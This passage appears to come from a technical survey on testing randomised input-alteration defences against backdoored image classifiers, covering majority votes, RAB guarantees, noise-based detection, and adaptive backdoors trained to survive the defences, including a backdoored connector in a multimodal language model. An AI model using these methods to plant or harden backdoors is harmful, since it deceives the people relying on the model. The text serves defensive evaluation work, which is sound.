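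BATT's trigger is a rotation of the image. A rotated image is still rotated after shrinking and shifting, so ShrinkPad had no effect. REFINE did much better in all four cases, but it needs unlabelled images similar to the training data and a network trained for each model. Once trained, REFINE also treats a given image the same way every time, so *R* is an ordinary success rate with no random draws to average over.

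The trade-off also varies greatly between attacks. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* includes tests of JPEG compression and smoothing on CIFAR-10 models with various backdoors:

| Attack | No defence | JPEG | Smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* | 93.2% / 73.8% | 79.1% / 50.8% | 39.9% / 3.3% |
| SSBA (a different faint pattern for each image) | 93.4% / 99.7% | 78.9% / 1.7% | 37.4% / 18.5% |
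| SIG (faint stripes) | 93.7% / 80.4% | 79.8% / 89.8% | 43.9% / 70.1% |
| LF (smooth, low-frequency pattern) | 93.5% / 86.1% | 79.6% / 86.7% | 39.5% / 88.0% |

JPEG compression almost eliminated SSBA but weakened no other attack as much, and it made SIG slightly more successful. Smoothing reduced the *BadNets* success rate to 3.3%, but only by severely reducing the classifier's accuracy. The LF trigger still had a success rate of 88.0% after smoothing. Errors alone can't explain that rate, because a model with 39.5% clean accuracy could label at most 67% of untriggered non-target images as the target.

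Rankings of defences are just as unstable. *Lite-BD* (2026) compared ten alterations against five attacks on CIFAR-10 and found that shrinking an image to half size and enlarging it again reduced the attack success rate most on average. Each test used only 100 images, so the standard error of a single rate could be up to five percentage points. *BAPLe++* (2026) reports that in medical image models, blurring left the backdoor largely intact on two tissue datasets, while Pixel Deflection severely reduced clean accuracy and sometimes raised the attack success rate. A defender therefore has to measure *R* and *C* on the model and data in question, against several kinds of trigger.

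### Majority votes

A defender can recover some of the lost accuracy by classifying several altered copies of each input and taking a vote. If the model classifies each altered copy of a clean image correctly with probability 0.8, then at least six of 11 independent copies are correct 98.8% of the time. But the vote strengthens whichever answer is already in the majority, and for a triggered input that may be the target label.

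Let *N* be an odd number of copies, and suppose the defence returns the target label when more than half of them receive it. For one triggered input, the number of votes for the target follows a binomial distribution, so the probability that the backdoor activates is

$$V_x = \sum_{k=(N+1)/2}^{N} \binom{N}{k} R_x^{\,k}\,(1-R_x)^{N-k}$$

The remaining success rate, *V*, is the average of *V_x* over inputs. Backdoors A and B from the previous section both have *R* = 0.6, but with 11 votes, *V* is 75.3% for A and 50.6% for B. Backdoor A has *R_x* = 0.6 on every input, so the majority vote activates it 75.3% of the time on each one. Backdoor B always activates on half of the inputs. On the other half, *R_x* = 0.2, and at least six of the 11 votes activate it only 1.2% of the time.

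| Copies in the vote | Backdoor A | Backdoor B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 55% |
| 11 | 75% | 51% |
| 101 | 98% | 50% |

As the number of copies grows, *V_x* approaches 1 on inputs where *R_x* is above one half and 0 where it is below. Backdoor A then works almost every time, so a defender would do better with a single copy. Backdoor B's success rate settles at 50%, the share of inputs on which its trigger is reliable.

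*R* does set limits on the result. Every activation requires more than half of that input's copies to return the target label. If the vote activates on a share *V* of inputs, at least *V*/2 of all copies must have returned the target, so *R* is at least *V*/2. The same argument applied to failures gives a lower limit:

$$2R - 1 \;\le\; V \;\le\; 2R$$

With *R* = 0.6, the remaining success rate could be anywhere from 20% to 100%. The limits are more useful when *R* is small. If a single random alteration leaves a success rate of 3%, a strict majority vote using the same alterations can leave at most 6%.

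Many defences return the most common label instead of requiring a strict majority. For these defences, even *R_x* isn't enough to predict the outcome. Suppose 40% of an input's copies receive the target label *t*. If the other 60% all receive the correct label, the defence returns the correct label. If they are spread evenly over nine other labels, each gets about 7% and the defence returns *t*. The tester should therefore record every label, not just *t*. The simplest test is to run the complete defence once on each of many triggered inputs and count how often the final answer is *t*. Each run of the defence is then one trial, although it takes *N* runs of the model.

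Xiang and colleagues tested a vote of this kind against WaNet. They trained 20 backdoored models on German traffic signs and 20 on photographs of house numbers. For each input, they made 1,024 copies with different Gaussian noise and took a majority vote. On both datasets, the average attack success rate fell quickly at low noise levels, with no clear loss of clean accuracy.

WaNet's subtle warp is apparently much easier to disrupt than the *BadNets* square, which survived even heavy noise of this kind. Even if a vote over 1,024 noisy copies defeats the trigger on every image, the model can still assign the target label to nearly half of the copies. The attack could therefore succeed far more often against a defender who uses only one copy.

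### How RAB turns votes into a guarantee

Measuring *R* covers only the triggers tested. Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, developed a defence with a mathematical guarantee against every trigger below a certain size. It adds noise during training as well as testing. The defender makes many copies of the training set, adds different Gaussian noise to each, trains a separate model on each copy, and combines their predictions by vote. Weber and colleagues used 1,000 models each for CIFAR-10 and MNIST.

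The models are trained on noisy images, so they perform badly on noiseless ones. RAB therefore adds noise to the test image. Each model uses the same noise pattern every time, generated from the model's own file, which makes the pattern part of the model and keeps the mathematics valid. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, this step raised the share of guaranteed correct answers from about 20% to about 80% for very small triggers.

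The guarantee depends on how hard it is to detect a faint pattern in noise. If the trigger is small relative to the noise, a statistician who sees one noisy training set will often be wrong about whether the attacker added the trigger before the noise, even with the best possible test. Training a model on that set and checking whether it gives an image a particular label is also a test of this kind, so the trigger can't change the probability of any label by more than it changes the probability that the best test comes out positive. If one label is more probable than the others by a wide enough margin, the trigger can't be what made it the most probable.

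Let *p_A* be a lower bound on the leading label's probability, *p_B* an upper bound on the runner-up's, σ the standard deviation of the noise, and *r* the number of poisoned training images. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If the attacker adds the same pattern δ to every poisoned image, the guarantee holds when

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \;<\; \frac{\sigma}{2\sqrt{r}}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

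Like *R_x*, *p_A* and *p_B* are label probabilities for a single input, but they also average over the noise in the training set. The defender estimates them from the votes.

With the CIFAR-10 setting of σ = 0.2, *p_A* = 0.9 and *p_B* = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.256/√*r*. The guarantee therefore covers a pattern of length 0.1, the size used in the experiments, if the attacker poisoned no more than six images. If all 1,000 models agree, *p_A* is about 0.993 at the paper's confidence level of 99.9%, and the limit rises to 24 images if *p_B* is taken as the remaining 0.007.

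These triggers are very faint. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a length of 0.1 spread evenly over a 3-by-3 colour square changes each value by about 0.02, or five steps on the usual 256-level scale. If an attacker poisons 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, or 1%, even a unanimous vote covers a change of only about one step. A white square on a grey background changes each value by more than a hundred times that amount.

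Weber and colleagues fine-tuned their CIFAR-10 models on 0.1% of the training data, so accuracy was low even without RAB. RAB reduced it from 59.9% to 56.7% in the test with a one-pixel trigger. RAB correctly classified 42.9% of the triggered images that had fooled an ordinary model, and the correct answer was also guaranteed for 24.5% of the same images. The 42.9% is the recovered accuracy, *Q*, on those images. The remaining 57.1% includes both successful attacks and ordinary mistakes, so it is an upper limit on the attack success rate.

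RAB guarantees only that the defended model will give the same answer as it would have if the attacker had changed the training labels but not the images. The guarantee can therefore hold even when the answer is wrong, because the false labels themselves can cause a mistake. The defender must also know a limit on the trigger's size and on the number of poisoned images, and must control the training. RAB therefore can't help someone who has downloaded a finished model, the situation for which Li and colleagues designed Flip and ShrinkPad.

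*Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (2025) extends the approach to language models, randomising both the models and their test inputs. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) treats randomness in training and testing as a single procedure and covers guarantees for either one alone as special cases.

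### Other triggers for the same backdoor

*R* also depends on the trigger procedure *A*. A defence can reduce *R* to the baseline for the trigger the attacker used in training and still leave the model open to a different one. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* presents evidence that such alternatives are easy to find. Its attack computes the average difference between the network's internal features for clean and triggered images, which gives a direction in which the trigger moves the features. It then makes many small changes to the pixels of a clean image that push the features in that direction and raise the score for the target label.

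Researchers repaired backdoored CIFAR-10 networks with two published methods, BAN and NAD, then retested them with both the original and the new triggers.

| Attack used in training | After BAN: original | After BAN: alternative | After NAD: original | After NAD: alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| WaNet | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Blended pattern | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
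| Input-Aware (different for each image) | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

A tester who tried only the original triggers would have concluded that the repairs had nearly succeeded. However, some of the alternative triggers may work without a backdoor, because searches of this kind can also fool ordinary networks, as the gradient search by Wang and colleagues did. The paper's clean networks provide a baseline only for the original triggers. Running the same search on a matching network that was never poisoned would show how much of the 63% to 87% is due to the backdoor.

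The experiments covered only defences that repair the model. The paper reasonably argues that filtering inputs for a known pattern must fail against a trigger that looks different, but random shifts and noise don't depend on recognising a particular pattern. They might even disrupt the alternative triggers more easily, since the search tailors each one to a single image and doesn't train it to work after alterations. A tester can check this by replacing *A* with the search procedure and measuring *R* again under the same *S*.

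### How researchers evaluate defences

Published results often omit measurements a defender needs. Abad and colleagues found that most defence papers don't discuss what the defence does to a model without a backdoor. When they ran different defences on unpoisoned CIFAR-100 models, average clean accuracy ranged from 82.4% with one defence to 3.6% with another. Only about 5% of the papers report running time, which matters a great deal for a defence that classifies 1,024 copies of every input.

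Many papers also report too little about how much their results vary. Abad and colleagues repeated one *BadNets* experiment ten times with each defence. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate fluctuated widely for more than half. They recommend repeating runs and reporting the spread as well as the average.

Even an average over several runs may not apply to someone else's models. *TARE* compared its own backdoored models with those from BackdoorBench, a public testing framework, using the same attack and the same fine-tuning defence. After the defence, the attack's average success rate was 1.5% in BackdoorBench's eleven runs and 36.9% in *TARE*'s eight. The authors could not identify the cause, although the backdoors also differed in strength before the defence. With ShrinkPad, the *BadNets* attack had a success rate of about 1.5% in the original experiments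 and 13.4% in those by Chen and colleagues, who used a different network.

Many defence papers also do not consider attackers who know of the defence. This matters especially for randomised preprocessing, because an attacker who knows the alterations can apply them to the poisoned images during training.

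## Retesting with backdoors trained for the defence

ShrinkPad-4 cut the success rate of a *BadNets* trigger to 1.6%, but that trigger never moved during training. An attacker who expects the defender to shrink and move the images can plant a different backdoor, which the defence may not weaken at all. To judge the defence, a tester has to measure *R* again on adaptive backdoors, which are trained with the defence's alterations in mind.

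Let *R_f*(*P*) be the average activation probability of model *f* when the alterations come from the distribution *P*. The defender chooses *P*, but the attacker chooses *f*. The defence is therefore only as good as the highest value an attacker can reach:

$$R^*(P) = \sup_f R_f(P)$$

where *f* ranges over backdoored models with acceptable clean accuracy. Nobody can compute this, because nobody can train every possible backdoor. Each backdoor tested gives a lower bound. A result of 1.6% shows only that *R\** is at least 1.6%, whereas a single result of 100% is enough to show that a prepared attacker can defeat the defence.

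### Training on altered triggers

Ordinary poisoning minimises the loss on clean images plus the loss on triggered ones. Li and colleagues changed the second part by averaging it over random alterations. In the present notation, the training objective is

$$\min_w \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_w(x_i), y_i\big) \;+\; \sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbb{E}_{S\sim P}\Big[\ell\big(f_w(S(A(x_j))), t\big)\Big]$$

where *w* stands for the model's weights and *P* for the alterations the attacker expects. The attacker doesn't need to know which alteration the defence will draw, only roughly what range it draws from.

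This average is closely related to *R*. The usual loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the target label. If the model returns some other label, *p* is at most one half, so the loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. It follows that

$$1 - R \;\le\; \frac{\text{average loss on altered triggered images}}{0.69}$$

An average loss of 0.01, for example, guarantees that *R* is at least 98.6% on the poisoned training images. Reducing the loss therefore raises *R*, but the guarantee holds only for alterations drawn from *P*. The tester has to measure whether the backdoor still works under other alterations.

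### The 2020 comparison

Li and colleagues trained adaptive backdoors with random mirroring followed by ShrinkPad, shrinking the image by up to four pixels. These are the success rates on VGG-19:

| Trigger | Training | No defence | Flip | ShrinkPad-2 | ShrinkPad-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* | Ordinary | 100% | 1.1% | 22.7% | 1.6% |
| *BadNets* | Adaptive | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
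| Blended pattern | Ordinary | 100% | 0.9% | 40.8% | 1.8% |
| Blended pattern | Adaptive | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100% | 98.7% |
| Label-consistent | Ordinary | 95.6% | 95.7% | 67.1% | 3.7% |
| Label-consistent | Adaptive | 86.0% | 86.3% | 97.2% | 90.9% |

The defence had no measurable effect on the adaptive *BadNets* backdoor. Adapting the label-consistent attack lowered its success rate without a defence by almost ten percentage points. Li and colleagues attributed this to that attack's smaller number of poisoned images, which gave the network fewer examples of a trigger that now varied.

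The objective above alters only the poisoned images. For this comparison, Li and colleagues also altered the clean training images, so that ShrinkPad's black border could not become a trigger. Maps of the most influential pixels suggest that the adaptive model still responded to the square. In that model, these pixels clustered around the square both before and after ShrinkPad, whereas in the ordinary model ShrinkPad shifted them to the object.

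In the control, the adaptive model is also trained to classify shrunken images and the ordinary model isn't, so the two differ in more than the trigger. The comparison lists only success rates. Anyone repeating it should also report clean accuracy, *C*, and the baseline, *B*, for both models.

For a physical test, Li and colleagues then printed some CIFAR-10 test images with the square added and photographed them from near and far, along with some pictures unlike any in the dataset. The adaptive model labelled every photograph they show "deer", and the ordinary model gave the true labels. This demonstration used only a few pictures and produced no success rate. Even ten successes out of ten would give a 95% lower bound of just 74% on the success rate, and that bound would apply only to the camera and lighting used.

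Later physical tests are more systematic. *CIS-BA* (2025) attacks systems that locate objects in a scene, and grades its test videos by lighting, angle and distance, which lets a reader see where a trigger starts to fail. The success rate was close to 100% in four videos and only about 5% lower in two with more extreme angles and longer distances. The trigger is based on how objects interact, so this result is weak evidence about printed squares.

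### How far the tolerance extends

The success rate of the 2020 adaptive backdoors fell sharply when the defence shrank images by more than the four pixels used in training. Li and colleagues advise defenders to shrink images by more than the attacker has prepared for, but a defender doesn't know how much that is, and the attacker can prepare for more. *BadNets* and blended backdoors trained with a larger maximum shrinkage still succeeded about 100% of the time against ShrinkPad-4.

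Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Poison Ink*, applied the same kind of adaptive training to a wider set of triggers and alterations. Their results on CIFAR-10 with VGG-19 were much less uniform:

| Trigger | Training | No alteration | Shrink and pad | Rotation (15°) | Crop and resize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* | Adaptive | 100% | 22.0% | 77.3% | 39.8% |
| SPM (faint checkerboard) | Adaptive | 99.9% | 9.7% | 68.4% | 9.0% |
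| FTrojan (pattern of fine detail) | Ordinary | 100% | 10.0% | 78.0% | 9.6% |
| FTrojan | Adaptive | 97.6% | 99.1% | 97.6% | 99.5% |
| Poison Ink (coloured edges) | Ordinary | 99.9% | 39.8% | 96.2% | 82.4% |
| Poison Ink | Adaptive | 99.9% | 83.1% | 96.9% | 87.5% |

The adaptive *BadNets* backdoor succeeded only 22% of the time after shrinking and padding, compared with 100% in the earlier experiments. Zhang and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training images instead of 25% and varied the trigger in more ways, and either change could explain the gap. They suggest that training can overfit to one alteration, as with SPM, which seems to have learned to tolerate rotation but few other alterations.

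A low *R* for an adaptive backdoor can therefore mean that the training went badly, not that the defence works. Here, FTrojan went from 10.0% to 99.1%, but a tester who had tried only *BadNets* and SPM would have concluded that shrinking and padding stops prepared attackers. It is therefore worth trying several triggers and training settings. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026), a theoretical analysis of poisoning, gives another reason to do so. For a fixed trigger strength at test time, the success rate peaks at a finite training trigger strength and then declines, so training on the most conspicuous version doesn't necessarily produce the strongest backdoor.

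### Triggers that change after training

An attacker can also make a backdoor tolerant without varying the trigger during training. In *Lilith*, the attacker poisons the training data with a single trigger, the anchor, and later uses a family of different triggers that the model has never seen. The attacker designs the anchor on a separate model so that images containing it form a tight cluster in the network's internal features, well inside the region for the target label. They then look for other patterns that place images in the same cluster.

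The main measure is the success rate averaged over this family. If *A*_θ adds trigger θ, it is

$$\text{ASR}_F = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\Big[\Pr_x\big[f(A_\theta(x)) = t \;\big|\; y \neq t\big]\Big]$$

Across 75 combinations of dataset, network and poisoning rate, the family's success rate was at least 90.0% and at most 5.4 percentage points below the anchor's. But the family's triggers are not arbitrary. In the standard CIFAR-10 test, triggers from the attacker's generator succeeded 97.1% of the time. Random triggers from the same restricted set of patterns averaged 75.0%, and screening them by their internal features raised this to 93.5%. Triggers from outside the set succeeded only 10.1% of the time.

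ASR*_F* averages over triggers that the attacker has picked, while *R* averages over alterations that the attacker doesn't control. A test of both should draw a trigger from the family, then an alteration from the defence:

$$R = \mathbb{E}_{\theta,\,x}\Big[\Pr_S\big[f(S(A_\theta(x))) = t\big]\Big]$$

*Lilith* also shows that testers can't assume a backdoor is fragile just because the poisoned data contained only one fixed pattern.

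An attacker can also adapt to a defence without changing the model again. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models*, planted a backdoor in the small network that passes image, sound and text features to a chat model. The attacker uses a search to tailor the input that activates it. JPEG compression reduced the success rate for images to zero at all three quality settings tested, but the rate recovered to between 82.5% and 93.0% when the search accounted for the compression. Blurring with a standard deviation of 1.0 also reduced the rate to zero, and it recovered to 97.5% after the attacker adapted. A retest should therefore let the trigger procedure *A* change as well as the model. These defences used fixed settings, and random ones might have been harder to plan for.

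### The 2026 face-classifier study

Cerreta and Costa (2026), in *Everyone's a little bit racist*, tested preprocessing against an attack that does not plant a backdoor. Their software can only send images to a classifier and read its outputs. It searches for a mask, a set of changes to the colour, brightness and texture of different regions of an image, that makes the classifier perform a second task. They used it on a commercial-grade filter for sexual and violent images. When they applied a suitable mask to a photograph of a face, the filter's output of "normal" or "not safe for work" roughly indicated the person's ethnicity, age group or gender.

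Cerreta and Costa then applied a shift of a few pixels, a blur, JPEG compression or a change of brightness to the masked photographs. The largest loss of accuracy was 2.1 percentage points. For gender, accuracy was 69.6% without preprocessing, 67.5% after the shift, and between 69.3% and 69.8% after the other changes. They conclude that light randomisation alone probably wouldn't stop the attack, and note that stronger randomisation remains untested.

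The conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence for it is narrow. Each perturbation had a fixed setting, so none of the tests was random. The results still apply to a defence that picks one of these four settings at random for each image, because its expected accuracy is the average of the four, or 69.1% for gender. The tests didn't include larger shifts or several changes at once. The measure also makes the losses look small. It averages the accuracies for the two groups, so guessing scores 50%. The mask beat that by 19.6 points, and the shift removed 2.1 of them, or about a tenth. Cerreta and Costa also selected and tested the masks on the same images.

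They also didn't apply any preprocessing while searching for the mask. Random alterations would make the answers noisier, which might slow down a search that can already take about 26 million queries. The alterations might also steer the search towards masks that tolerate them. Since the model contains no planted backdoor, the study can't show how a backdoor trained for the defence would perform.

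### Crossing the training and test distributions

A tester can organise the retest as a table. Each row is a backdoored model *f_i*, trained on triggers altered according to a distribution *P_i*. Each column is a distribution *Q_j* for testing. The cells contain

$$R_{ij} = \Pr_{x,\,S\sim Q_j}\big[f_i(S(A(x))) = t\big]$$

The rows of the results table should include an ordinary backdoor, one trained on the defence's own distribution of alterations, and one trained on a wider range. The columns should include no alteration, the defence's distribution, a wider version of it, and a held-out family, which is a type of alteration that none of the backdoors was trained on. The tester should choose the held-out family before seeing any results.

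Suppose the defence shifts each image at random by up to four pixels along each axis. Suppose also that a backdoor always works for shifts up to one pixel beyond the largest in its training, and never for larger ones. The held-out family mirrors half of the images, and mirroring disables the trigger.

| Backdoor trained on | No alteration | Shifts up to 4 (the defence) | Shifts up to 8 | Mirroring half (held out) |
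|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alteration | 100% | 11% | 3% | 50% |
| Shifts up to 4 | 100% | 100% | 42% | 50% |
| Shifts up to 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The result for the defence is the highest value in its column, 100%, not the 11% in the first row. The cells where a backdoor is tested on its own training distribution show whether the adaptive training worked. If one of them is low, as it was for *BadNets* in Zhang's experiments, the tester should improve the training before drawing conclusions about the defence. The held-out column shows whether the backdoor has become tolerant of changes in general or only of those used in its training.

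Each cell also needs its own *C* and *B*, and each row needs several models. The tester should measure the highest-scoring model again on new images, because the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high.

The ordinary backdoor belongs in the table even though it is the easiest to stop. Abad and colleagues found that defences that cope with hard cases can fail on simple ones, and one defence they tested left *BadNets* with a success rate of 93.8%. Papers more often leave out the rows for adaptive backdoors. About 67% of defence papers from security conferences considered an attacker who adapts, but only about 55% of those from AI conferences did.

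### Secret or wider randomness

The individual random draw is always secret, but this gives little protection because the attacker trains on the average over draws. Keeping the distribution secret helps more. In the example, a defender who secretly switched from shifts to mirroring would cut the success rate of both adaptive backdoors from 100% to 50%, although the ordinary backdoor's would rise from 11% to 50%. The benefit lasts only until an attacker includes mirroring in training, and mirroring, cropping and compression are easy to guess. Zhang's results suggest that preparing for many alterations at once is difficult with some triggers, so secrecy may still stop less capable attackers.

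Research on adversarial examples, in which an attacker alters the input to fool an honestly trained model, gives more reason for doubt. The Barrage of Random Transforms defence applies many kinds of random alterations to the input. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) found that earlier tests had overstated its strength because they approximated the model's gradients poorly. In *DRIFT* (2025), attackers who averaged gradients over many random draws reduced accuracy under this defence to below 10% on two of the networks tested. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) found that deterministic versions of randomised defences were no less robust. An attacker who can only poison data doesn't see the victim's gradients, so these results are a reason for caution about backdoor defences but don't measure how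 well they work.

Randomness can also help an attacker who is able to try again. If the trigger works on an input with probability *R_x*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1-R_x)^k$$

If *R_x* is 5%, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 64%. A deterministic defence would give the same result on every attempt. The effect of retrying matters for an upload filter that accepts repeated submissions, but less for a camera that sees a sign once.

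Using a wider range of random changes forces the attacker to prepare for more of them, but it also lowers the model's accuracy on ordinary images. In Zhang's tests on ImageNet photographs, shrinking and padding lowered the *BadNets* model's clean accuracy from 80.8% to 73.9%. Li and colleagues found that training on a wider range hardly affected the success rate of *BadNets* and the blended pattern, but weakened the label-consistent attack, which poisons few images. Wider randomness is therefore most promising against attackers who can poison only a little data.

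To see whether the randomisation is worthwhile, a tester can retrain the adaptive backdoors for each width and plot the highest *R* against clean accuracy. If *R* stays near 100% at every acceptable level of accuracy, the randomisation protects only against attackers who didn't expect it. However, a trigger that survives so much alteration may be easier to detect.

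## When a robust trigger gives the backdoor away

If a backdoor survives random alterations, the model returns the target label for many inputs, not just exact copies of the trigger. If some of those inputs are close to ordinary ones, a defender may be able to find the backdoor without ever seeing the trigger. An attacker would then have to choose between a fragile backdoor and a detectable one. Xiang and colleagues proved a version of this tradeoff for small triggers and Gaussian noise, but their proof doesn't cover large triggers. Some training methods also produce backdoors that tolerate mild noise and still evade several detectors.

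### From robustness to detection

The argument has five steps:

1. Noise seldom stops the trigger, so the model returns *t* for most noisy copies of a triggered input.
2. The trigger is small compared with the noise, so noisy copies of the ordinary input and of the triggered input are hard to tell apart.
3. The model therefore also returns *t* for many noisy copies of the ordinary input, whatever the input shows.
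4. Models without a backdoor do not favour a single label this strongly.
5. A defender can measure the excess with a few clean inputs, without knowing the trigger or the target.

The middle step can be made exact. Let δ = *A(x)* − *x* be the change the trigger makes, σ the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ the normal distribution function. If the trigger works on noisy copies of *A(x)* with probability *R_x*, then

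$$\Pr_{\varepsilon}\big[f(x+\varepsilon)=t\big] \;\ge\; \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(R_x)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

The right-hand side describes the best arrangement for the attacker, where all the inputs that activate the backdoor lie on the far side of the triggered image from the ordinary image. Any other arrangement puts more of these inputs within reach of random changes to the ordinary image.

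Suppose *R_x* is 0.95. If the trigger's length equals σ, the model must return *t* for at least 74% of noisy copies of the ordinary image. The minimum falls to 36% if the trigger is twice as long and to 9% if it is three times as long. A ten-class model that returned each label equally often would return *t* for 10% of the copies, so a trigger of length 3σ need not make *t* noticeably more common than the other labels.

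### Local dominant probability

Xiang and colleagues built their detector, CBD, on this excess. The defender takes one clean, correctly classified image from each of the *K* classes, adds noise to each many times, and records how often the model returns each label. The local dominant probability is the highest average share that any label receives:

$$s = \max_{k}\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \Pr_{\varepsilon}\big[f(x_i+\varepsilon)=k\big]$$

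In a clean ten-class model under very mild noise, every image keeps its label and *s* is about 0.1. If a backdoor makes the model classify at least 74% of each image's noisy copies as "deer", *s* is at least 0.74.

Heavier noise can make a clean model favour one label too, so the defender needs to know which values of *s* are normal for clean models. A defender who had a clean model of the same kind would use it instead of the suspect, so one is rarely available for comparison. Xiang and colleagues instead train shadow models with the suspect model's architecture on a small set of clean images. With 100 shadow models and a significance level of 5%, the detector raises an alarm if the suspect's *s* is higher than that of at least 95 shadow models.

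Combining this threshold, *s*\*, with the inequality above gives a condition under which the detector must raise an alarm:

$$\max_i \lVert A(x_i)-x_i\rVert_2 \;<\; \sigma\Big(\Phi^{-1}(\pi)-\Phi^{-1}(s^*)\Big)$$

Here π is the lowest *R_x* among the images used. With σ = 1 and *s*\* = 0.6, the condition covers these triggers:

| Lowest activation probability, π | Guaranteed detection up to length |
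|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.07 |
| 0.95 | 1.39 |
| 0.90 | 1.03 |
| 0.70 | 0.27 |
| 0.50 | No guarantee |

On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, a length of 1.39 spread evenly over a 3-by-3 colour square changes each value by 0.27, or 68 of the usual 256 brightness levels. A length of 0.27 spread the same way changes each value by only 13 levels. A threshold of 0.6 is realistic because clean models of house numbers in one experiment had an average *s* of about 0.44, with a standard deviation of 0.12.

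Using the lowest *R_x* makes the condition stricter than necessary. The proof bounds each image separately before taking the minimum, so a tester who knows the trigger can average the separate bounds instead. Suppose a trigger of length 1 has *R_x* = 0.99 on nine images and 0.5 on the tenth. The published condition gives no guarantee, because π is 0.5. But the average of the separate bounds is 0.83, which is above 0.6, so an alarm is certain.

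### How many backdoors the detector caught

To test the guarantee, Xiang and colleagues made 50 backdoored models for each of four image datasets, giving each model its own random trigger with a length of at most 0.75. They kept only models whose attack success rate was at least 90%. In an appendix, they repeated the test with triggers between 0.75 and 1.5 in length. In the table, "guaranteed" means the backdoor met the condition above.

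| Images | Small triggers: detected / guaranteed | False alarms | Larger triggers: detected / guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 100% / 98% | 0% | 100% / 68% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 100% / 84% | 0% | 100% / 76% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98% / 98% | 6% | 100% / 100% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 72% / 40% | 10% | 84% / 28% |

These are the best results over a range of noise levels and thresholds, so a defender who has to pick the settings in advance should expect somewhat less. In a second experiment, Xiang and colleagues chose the noise level from the shadow models alone and tested three familiar triggers, with 20 models for each cell:

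| Trigger | GTSRB: detected / guaranteed | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* patch | 90% / 15% | 95% / 65% | 75% / 25% |
| Faint chessboard | 95% / 85% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Blended pattern | 95% / 35% | 90% / 80% | 60% / 40% |
| None (false alarms) | 0% | 0% | 25% |

The *R_x* needed for the guarantee rises quickly with the trigger's length, as the patches on traffic signs show. Each patch was only two pixels square, but it covered 12 colour values. If each value changed by half the brightness range, the trigger's length was 1.7. With σ = 1 and a threshold of 0.6, the guarantee would then require *R_x* to be at least 97.6% on every image. The detector still caught 90% of these backdoors, because the condition is sufficient for detection but not necessary.

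The false alarms on CIFAR-10 come partly from the threshold. Shadow models learn from little data, and some have an unusually high *s*, which raises the threshold and causes backdoors to be missed. For the results in this table, Xiang and colleagues therefore excluded the 20 highest of the 100 values as outliers, so a suspect model's *s* had to exceed only 76 of the original 100. If clean models behaved just like the shadow models, about a quarter of them would be flagged, and 5 of the 20 clean CIFAR-10 models were. Keeping all 100 values removed those false alarms but reduced detection of the CIFAR-10 patches from 75% to 50%. These rates are rough because there were so few clean models. The 95% Wilson interval for 5 out of 20 runs from 11% to 47%, and 0 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to 14%.

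The noise in these tests was also far stronger than any camera or usable defence would produce. Xiang and colleagues increased it until the shadow models gave the original label less than 10% of the time, which required a standard deviation of 1.14 for CIFAR-10 and 1.15 for the traffic signs. Since pixel values run from 0 to 1, a typical change to a pixel value was larger than the difference between black and white. The heaviest noise in the 2020 experiments by Li and colleagues was about 15 times weaker, and even that was too strong for a usable classifier.

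A tester therefore can't use an *R* measured under mild noise in the condition with σ = 1.14, because both must use the same σ. Under mild noise, the guarantee covers only faint triggers. At the noise level Li and colleagues used, with an activation probability of 0.95 and a threshold as low as 0.2, it stops at a length of about 0.2, and most visible patches are several times longer. Surviving all the noise a classifier can tolerate is therefore not enough to expose a *BadNets* square to this detector.

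### Entropy around a triggered input

Grosse and colleagues looked for the same effect around triggered inputs instead of ordinary ones. Their measure is the entropy of the labels that the model returns for noisy copies of an image:

$$H(x) = -\sum_{k} p_k(x)\,\ln p_k(x)$$

where *p_k* is the share of noisy copies that receive label *k*. They call a low value smoothness, because the model's answer hardly changes in the neighbourhood of the image.

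Unlike *R_x*, entropy doesn't depend on which label is most common. If the model labels every noisy copy of a triggered cat "deer", the entropy is 0 and *R_x* is 1. If the backdoor has failed and every copy is labelled "cat", the entropy is still 0 but *R_x* is 0. Entropy can also vary while *R_x* stays the same. When 60% of the copies are labelled "deer", the entropy is 0.67 if the rest all receive one other label and 1.55 if they are spread evenly over nine. Entropy is useful to a defender who doesn't know the target label and so can't calculate *R_x*, but a tester who knows the target loses information by using it.

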